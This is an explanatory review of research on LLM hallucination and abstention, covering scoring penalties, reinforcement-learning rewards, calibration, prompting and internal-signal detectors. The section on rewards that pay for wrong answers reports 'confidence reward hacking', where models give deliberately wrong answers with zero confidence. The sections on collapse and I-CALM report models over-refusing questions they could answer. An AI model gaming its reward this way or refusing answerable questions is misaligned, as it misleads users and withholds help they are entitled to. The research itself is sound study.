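Most of the tests developers use to compare models also reward guessing. In OpenAI's 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that such scores influence models even if nobody trains on them directly, because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and architectures.

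### A penalty that sets the threshold

As with the penalties proposed for SimpleQA, a deduction for wrong answers makes guessing pay only above a certain confidence. Kalai and colleagues start from that threshold, t, and set the penalty to match: a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, against 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A guess with an 80% chance is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula and the later *Nature* version both give 3.)

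Exams such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT have used stated penalties of this kind. Giving t points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentives and is simpler to understand, so the *Nature* experiments used that wording.

### Rewards with three outcomes

TruthRL, the method that CalibraRL refines, uses the rule as a training reward with a threshold of 50%, so a wrong answer loses 1 point. Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less probable the reply becomes.

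Suppose a group has one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If the reward is −1 for everything except a right answer, both replies earn the same and the model learns nothing from them. A three-outcome reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so the abstention is above average and becomes more probable. If the group instead has one right answer and one abstention, the abstention is below average and becomes less probable. The three-outcome reward therefore encourages abstention where the model finds no right answer and discourages it where the model sometimes finds one.

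The table shows results without retrieval, averaged over four sets of factual questions. Wei and colleagues call the error rate the "hallucination rate". The abstention rates are what remains after subtracting the rates of right and wrong answers from 100%.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instructions only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
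| | Fine-tuning on reference answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

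TruthRL cut Llama's error rate by more than half and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Qwen's error rate fell by almost four fifths, and its accuracy fell by four points. After R-Tuning, Qwen made about as few errors as it did after TruthRL but gave only half as many right answers, so many of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered.

The right-or-wrong reward produced the highest accuracy in both models and almost no abstentions. TruthRL's accuracy was 10.0 points lower in Qwen and 5.7 points lower in Llama, but its error rates were 57.7 and 42.8 points lower. Of the extra answers the models gave under the right-or-wrong reward, only about one in seven was right for Qwen and one in eight for Llama, so most of TruthRL's additional abstentions were justified at a threshold of 50%. With retrieved passages, TruthRL lowered Llama's error rate from 54% to 19% and raised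 its accuracy from 38% to 44%.

### Changing the value of an abstention

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for abstaining. If a model's chance of being right is q, answering earns 2q − 1 on average, so the model should abstain when q is below (1 + r)/2. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on about 8,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option.

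| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, a model never scores better on average by abstaining than by guessing, and neither model abstained. Higher rewards led to more abstentions, but the trade-off was poor. With a reward of 0, Qwen3's share of right answers fell by about ten points from before training, and its share of wrong answers did not fall. With a reward of 0.3, both shares fell by about 17 points. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards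 reduce errors without severe losses, but they tested on only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by as much as ten points. TruthRL's results are stronger evidence that this kind of reward can work.

On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, even when it had permission to, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. The trained model answered 66% correctly and 34% wrongly and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39% of the problems and answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly. Abstaining seems to have reduced correct answers by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by only 8, although the two runs used slightly different rewards. Starting from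 R-Tuning was worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the high share of "I don't know" replies after R-Tuning, about 60%, from which the model did not recover.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, a model trained with penalties for errors drifts towards abstaining on every question, including those it can answer. This probably explains why Granite abstained on every question at a reward of 0.3.

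Let a be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining, and let m be the average reward for answering it. Training adjusts an internal score v, and a logistic function turns v into a. The training signal, which is the rate at which the average reward changes with v, equals

a(1 − a) · m

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Training therefore gives a model that almost always abstains very little push to start answering again, even on questions where answering would earn more reward. Che and colleagues show that the usual penalty for departing from the original model cannot prevent this drift, because its effect is scaled by the same factor and shrinks with it.

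Collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average. The model must use the same weights for easy and hard questions, so that training on hard ones also makes it answer fewer easy ones. And the model must be able to abstain during training.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0. Answering an easy question then earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the model should answer only the easy ones. But the much larger losses on hard questions push down the answer rate for both kinds. As the model abstains more, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. In simulations with these numbers, the trained model stopped answering entirely,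 even when it had a strong signal of which questions were easy and the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions.

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions and tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. All three repetitions gave the same result. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also almost stopped answering within ten steps, and it stayed that way for roughly 6,000 more before recovering on most of the questions.

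The results from Jha and colleagues fit this account. Granite got 47% of the medical questions right without an "I don't know" option, so it would have averaged about −0.06 points per question by answering everything. It abstained on most questions when the reward for abstaining was higher than that (0 or 0.3) and on few or none when the reward was lower. Qwen3 would have averaged about 0.35 by answering everything, more than any of the abstention rewards, and it never collapsed. Stronger models are less likely to collapse at low penalties, but a high penalty can put them at risk too. A model with 79% accuracy, the best so far on the current version of AA-Omniscience, would gain 0.58 points per question by answering everything at a penalty of 1 but lose 1.1 points at a penalty of 9.

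GRPO can erase the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Once answers become rare, training behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%, whatever values the developer chose. With an intended penalty of 4.5, the model would learn to answer questions it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, when it should abstain.

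To fix this, Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a program withholds low-confidence answers only after training. The reward combines points for a correct answer with points for accurate confidence. With this reward, the share of answers that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 98% cleared it and accuracy reached 94%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that confidence written in words would work as well.

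The evidence for the collapse is also narrow. Che and colleagues used one family of models, forced the first token to be either "answer" or "refuse", and did not test models that phrase their own refusals. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its penalty is only 1 and because answering every training question probably did not lose points overall. The second reason is uncertain, since both of TruthRL's models gave more wrong answers than right ones before training, at least on the test questions without retrieval.

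### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already combined correctness and confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

R = y − (y − c)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when right and −0.6² = −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20.

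A model that states confidence c in an answer with probability q of being correct receives an average reward of q² − (c − q)². The second term is zero when c equals q, so the model does best when it is calibrated. The first term grows with q, so finding better answers also increases the reward.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a program applies every threshold t from 0 to 1 to the same answer, keeping the answer whenever the stated confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, which are the rule's points multiplied by 1 − t. He, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the RLCR reward equals twice the average score over all thresholds. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, whereas TruthRL does so for only one.

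He and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, once with RLCR and once with a right-or-wrong reward. Learning to state a confidence hardly affected accuracy. Pooled over eight tests of maths, science and factual knowledge, accuracy was 57.4% with RLCR and 58.2% with the right-or-wrong reward in the smaller model, and 64.2% and 64.0% in the larger one. Their main measure of usefulness is the average score over ten values of a threshold t, from 0 to 0.9, where a right answer scores 1 − t points, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. RLCR raised this average from 0.167 to 0.235 in the smaller model and from 0.195 to 0.236 in the larger one.

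### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Developers need to balance correctness and calibration when they design rewards, because a model rewarded for calibration alone can score perfectly by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows which rewards allow it.

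If RLCR's calibration penalty were doubled, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right would score better by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. The reward would become y − 2(y − c)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. A calibrated model with probability q of being right would average q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 50%. At q = 30%, giving its best answer would average −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. Under RLCR itself, the best answer averages 0.3² = 0.09, so the model should still give it.

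Experiments with Qwen2.5 3B largely confirmed the theory. Tan and colleagues used HotpotQA questions after removing two of the supplied passages at random, which made some questions much harder. A model trained for correctness alone correctly answered 63% of the easy questions, 43% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. RLCR's reward gave almost the same results (63%, 42% and 20%). With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell to 53%, 23% and 10%, so the relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, where the theory predicts that abstaining earns more reward than trying to answer. On one set of difficult maths problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

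RLCR gives calibration as much weight as it can without making hacking worthwhile. But at that weight, the model has very little incentive to improve on very hard questions, because raising its chance of being right from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 points. This is one reason Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. In their own experiments, they gave it twice as much.

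A developer can also choose whether a model should lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. RLCR penalises both equally. Tan and colleagues constructed other rewards that penalise one more than the other, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted as intended. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. Rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily might suit medical or legal uses, but the most cautious one reduced accuracy on the easiest group of the difficult maths problems to 33%, compared with 51% under RLCR.

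### Following a confidence target in the prompt

A program or a person still has to turn a stated confidence into a decision. With the threshold rule, the user could instead write a target such as 90% in the prompt, and the model would abstain whenever its confidence was below the target. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained a model on randomly chosen targets with the matching penalties, but the model behaved almost identically at every target. Other researchers argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every level of caution.

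He and colleagues trace the failure to the training algorithm. Most groups of replies contained only one or two different rewards, for instance abstentions and wrong answers. In such groups GRPO again erases the penalty's size, so a target of 90% and a target of 50% produced the same training signal. Their method, RLEC, makes three changes:

- It subtracts the group's average reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty has a larger effect.
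- It multiplies all rewards by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target. At a target of 90%, an error costs 9 points and a right answer earns 1 when b is 0. When b is 1, the error costs 0.9 and the right answer earns 0.1. The threshold stays the same, but high targets no longer dominate the training.
- It raises b steadily from 0 to 1. The large penalties at the start teach the model to tell targets apart, and the smaller ones later keep training stable.

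When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model's behaviour again became nearly the same at every target. With the full method, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the smaller Qwen3's average abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the average accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the 90% target. On maths competition problems, the larger model's abstention rate rose smoothly as the target increased in steps of one percentage point, whereas all of RLCR's stated confidences were multiples of 10%.

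The table compares the methods by the average score over ten thresholds. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Test | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | All eight tests | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| | AA-Omniscience | −0.173 | −0.004 | −0.048 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | −0.213 | −0.094 | −0.107 |
| Qwen3 30B | All eight tests | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
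| | AA-Omniscience | −0.198 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

RLEC did better than RLCR in the larger model and slightly worse in the smaller one. The two tests of obscure facts matter most for hallucination, and every score on them is negative, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question. The larger model's calibration under RLCR barely carried over to these facts, possibly because the training data consisted of maths problems and HotpotQA questions. A model can learn from such data to recognise when its reasoning is unreliable without learning which names and dates it never stored.

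### Stating the stakes without any training

Users cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can describe the stakes in a prompt. The *Nature* experiments tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. GPT-5's share of right answers exceeded its share of wrong ones by 5 percentage points without scoring instructions, and by 18 points when the prompt explained a scoring rule with a 50% threshold. The same margin rose from 2 to 22 points for Grok 4, from 7 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 43 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, the models abstained more often but still not often enough, and all four scored below zero.

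*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence along with its answer. The prompt also gives the payoffs, usually +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", which correspond to a confidence threshold of 70% for answering. Finally, it lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

Zong and colleagues measured over-refusal on PopQA questions by making the model give its best guess after every abstention. They counted an abstention as useful if the guess was wrong and as an over-refusal if it was right. They compared I-CALM with a plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a program that prompts the model for its confidence and keeps only the answers with the highest confidence. The program and I-CALM answered the same share of questions, so their results are directly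 comparable.

| Model | Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% |
| | Confidence cut-off | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 17.8% |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 16.4% |
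| | Confidence cut-off | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 14.8% |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 99.4% |
| | Confidence cut-off | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 36.1% |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 19.5% |

With the plain instruction, Llama abstained on almost everything and GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its right answers, while Gemini withheld only 16%. I-CALM kept over-refusal below 20% in all three models. It did much better than the confidence cut-off only for Llama, and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini. Even with I-CALM, between a third and a half of the answers the models gave were wrong.

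Asking GPT-5 mini to state its confidence reduced over-refusal. When Zong and colleagues removed that request, the model answered only 25% of the questions. It answered 76% without the payoffs and 68% without the principles, and in both cases a larger share of its answers was wrong.

The models do not seem to use the announced payoffs to calculate when to answer. In a test on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have restricted it to answers it was more than 99% sure of, but the share of wrong answers it withheld stayed at about 48%. Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 should have stopped it from answering at all, since a right answer still earned only 1 point. The model abstained more but still gave 68% of the answers it had right. Announced payoffs can make a model more cautious, but a developer has to test how cautious a given payoff makes it.

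## Using a model's internal signals to detect and prevent false statements

Prompts and rewards rely on the model to express its uncertainty in words. A program can instead look for signs of uncertainty in the numbers the network computes while it writes, or in how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. The better detectors rank a right statement above a wrong one roughly 80% to 90% of the time. That is good enough for a warning or a training signal, but a system that declines to answer whenever there is a warning still loses many correct answers.

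### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A transformer's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, mix many properties together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates these properties by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a single recognisable property. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that track whether Google's Gemma 2 models can recall facts about a person or thing.

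Researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked language models about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then measured how often each of the model's internal features was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A few features in the middle layers responded almost exclusively to one group, whatever the type of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

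To find out whether these features affect the model's replies, the team added a feature's direction d to the activations with strength α:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model abstain on nearly all test questions about unknown names. It even declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced abstentions, and in one example the model invented details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction sharply reduced abstentions.

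The features also affect recall. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Some heads in the later layers carry facts from a name to the position where the model writes its answer. The unknown-name direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was famous, and the known-name direction increased it.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled abstention in the chat model. Training a model to say "I don't know", as Meta did with Llama 3, may therefore work partly by connecting a new reply to a signal that pretraining already produced. However, the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was also about twice as long as the activations themselves, so the interventions don't show how much the features matter at their normal strength.

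A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, leaving out questions on which the model abstained. The best feature in the older Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

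### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by mapping which features activate or suppress which others as the model starts its reply. They found a group of "can't answer" features that lead the model to decline and are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When the model recognises a name, "known answer" features activate and suppress this group.

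When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became less active and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. For Michael Jordan, suppressing the "known answer" features sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

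Some interventions did not work as expected. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Many of the effects also required activating the features far more strongly than normal, so the map probably covers only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism helps explain one common kind of hallucination. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several "known answer" features, although the model could not recall one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without intervention when they asked about a less famous researcher, whose name did not activate the features.

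The same mechanism may explain why models in the HalluHard test hallucinated more about obscure works than about invented ones, since even slight familiarity could stop a model from refusing to answer. A fix that only strengthened the response to unfamiliar names would not prevent these errors.

### Semantic entropy

Reading features requires access to a model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have, but they can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers vary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one attempt and answer "KRAS G12D" on another.

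Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about France's capital. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead:

1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in their main experiments, sorts the answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
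3. A program computes the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into cluster c. The standard version estimates P(c) from the model's probabilities for the sampled answers. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster, so it works even if the developer hides the probabilities, and it performs about as well.

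Suppose seven of the ten answers have one meaning, two have another and one has a third. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. An operator can set an entropy threshold above which the system abstains, searches the web or warns the user.

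Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's final activations. The probe did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Semantic entropy does not have this weakness, because it needs no training on labelled answers.

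The method detects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it ten times, the entropy is zero. The clustering can also separate answers that agree. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

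Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as writing one, and comparing them takes more. The check in the *Nature* study by Kalai and colleagues uses the same idea with less computation, abstaining when two answers disagree. Checking longer texts takes even more work. To check GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues split them into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

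### Probes that flag names and dates as the model writes

A probe can score every token of a long answer without any extra samples. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details. The simplest version computes

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

The vector h_i is the activation at token i, taken about 95% of the way through the layers, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. The logistic function σ turns w·h_i + b into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated detail. This adds only one dot product per token, a negligible amount of computation for the model, so the probe can raise a warning before the model finishes its sentence.

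Most of the cost comes from labelling the training data. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web to check the details in each long answer and marked them as supported or unsupported. The team used about 25,000 labelled answers from five models for their main results. For a stronger version of the probe, they also trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights inside the language model. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token.

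| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data included no medical prompts from this test and no maths problems, so the probes learned something broader than the details in that data. They beat semantic entropy, unlike the probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested, which had only 400 training questions from each set and gave one score to a whole answer. Their advantage is less consistent on short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the simple probe scored 0.92, about the same as semantic entropy (0.91) and slightly below token entropy (0.94). Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long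 answers than probes trained on long answers, so developers can't avoid the expensive labels by training on trivia questions.

The labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 details. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The same system labelled the long answers used for training and testing, so a probe can score well partly by reproducing the system's mistakes.

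An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of the supported details, the best probes detected about 70% of the hallucinated ones. If an answer contains 100 names and dates, ten of them false, such a probe would flag about seven false details and nine true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make models abstain on SimpleQA, stopping an answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised the share of its answers that were correct, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. The researchers judge this impractical for most real uses.

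The probes can also miss false claims that contain no invented detail. For example, an answer may credit a real discovery to a real scientist who didn't make it, so only the link between them is false. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes catch some of these errors, but the team did not design them to do so.

The probes also worked on text that other models had written, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so they can't depend mainly on signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text. They seem to use what the model reading the text has stored about its subject. This would explain why probes on larger models did better and why text from larger models was harder to check. In one test, a probe trained on another model's labelled answers did almost as well as one trained on its own model's answers, so developers can share labelled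 data.

### DoLa

A detected false statement stays in the text unless another part of the system acts on it. Two methods from 2023 instead used internal signals to change the text as the model wrote it. One of them, *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), compared the model's final prediction with the one it would have made at an earlier layer.

Software can apply the model's final scoring step to the output of any layer. For the capital of Washington State, the wrong answer "Seattle" is already likely in the early layers and stays about as likely throughout. The right answer, "Olympia", becomes likely only in the later layers, which seem to contribute more factual knowledge. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has grown. For each new token, the software takes these steps:

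1. It computes the prediction of the last layer, q_N, and the predictions of several earlier layers.
2. It selects the earlier layer M whose prediction q_M differs most from q_N.
3. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer. Otherwise a very unlikely token could win just because its probability had grown from almost nothing.
4. It gives the remaining tokens new probabilities in proportion to q_N / q_M.

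Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" 45% and "Olympia" 40%, and the earlier layer gives them 40% and 5%. The ratios are 1.125 and 8. If no other token passes the third step, the probability of "Olympia" becomes 8 / 9.125, or about 88%. The method needs no training, and it slowed text generation by only 1% to 8%.

The main test was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions. A trained grading model rated each answer for truth and informativeness. The reply "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the main score counts only answers that are both true and informative. The table shows the results for Meta's original LLaMA models with and without DoLa. The share of false answers is 100% minus the share rated true.

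| Model | True and informative | False | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.9% → 40.8% | 69.6% → 57.9% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 32.4% → 44.6% | 61.2% → 51.2% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA 33B | 31.7% → 49.1% | 37.5% → 43.6% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 34.8% → 49.2% | 49.8% → 45.7% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

DoLa raised the main score by 12 to 17 points, but the reasons differed by model. In the two smaller models, the share of false answers fell by about 10 to 12 points. The 33B model gave more false answers, and its score rose because it abstained much less often. For example, its answer to a question about the effects of red shoes changed from a refusal to comment to a claim that red shoes make it harder to hide. A user who cares most about avoiding errors would be worse off with DoLa on this model.

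### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, changed a model's activations. They first trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA 7B to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best probe correctly classified 83% of answers it had not seen. The probes' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy when writing answers, which suggested that the activations contained information the text did not reflect.

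The method ranks the heads by the accuracy of their probes, selects the best K and adds this vector to the output of each as the model writes:

α · σ · θ

- θ is the "truthful" direction for that head, which points from its average activation on false answers to its average activation on true ones.
- σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, which adjusts the shift to the head's normal range.
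- α is the strength of the intervention.

For LLaMA 7B, the team chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. The added vector never changes, so a developer can store it in the model's weights, and the intervention then adds almost no computation.

On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Vicuna's share of true answers rose by 33 points, more than its combined score, because some of the additional true answers were uninformative. As the shift gets stronger, the combined score rises at first, then falls because the model replies "I have no comment" more often.

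On the original LLaMA 7B, the simpler method of putting examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention. When the team used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, the intervention raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Prompting with examples from the same share of the questions raised it to 49.5%. Combining the two methods gave 51.4%, only about two points more than prompting alone.

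### How both methods did on other tests

TruthfulQA was a favourable test for inference-time intervention, because the truthful directions came from other questions in the same set. Li and colleagues applied the same directions, unadjusted, to three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On the first two, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4, which is easier than recalling the answer. DoLa's gains outside TruthfulQA were also modest, at 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, and −0.3 to 2.8 points on school maths problems.

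*Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (2024) reports that shifting activations worsened performance in experiments, possibly because it disturbs the model's reasoning. Its proposed method leaves the activations unchanged and adjusts token probabilities to favour answers in which the model has high confidence.

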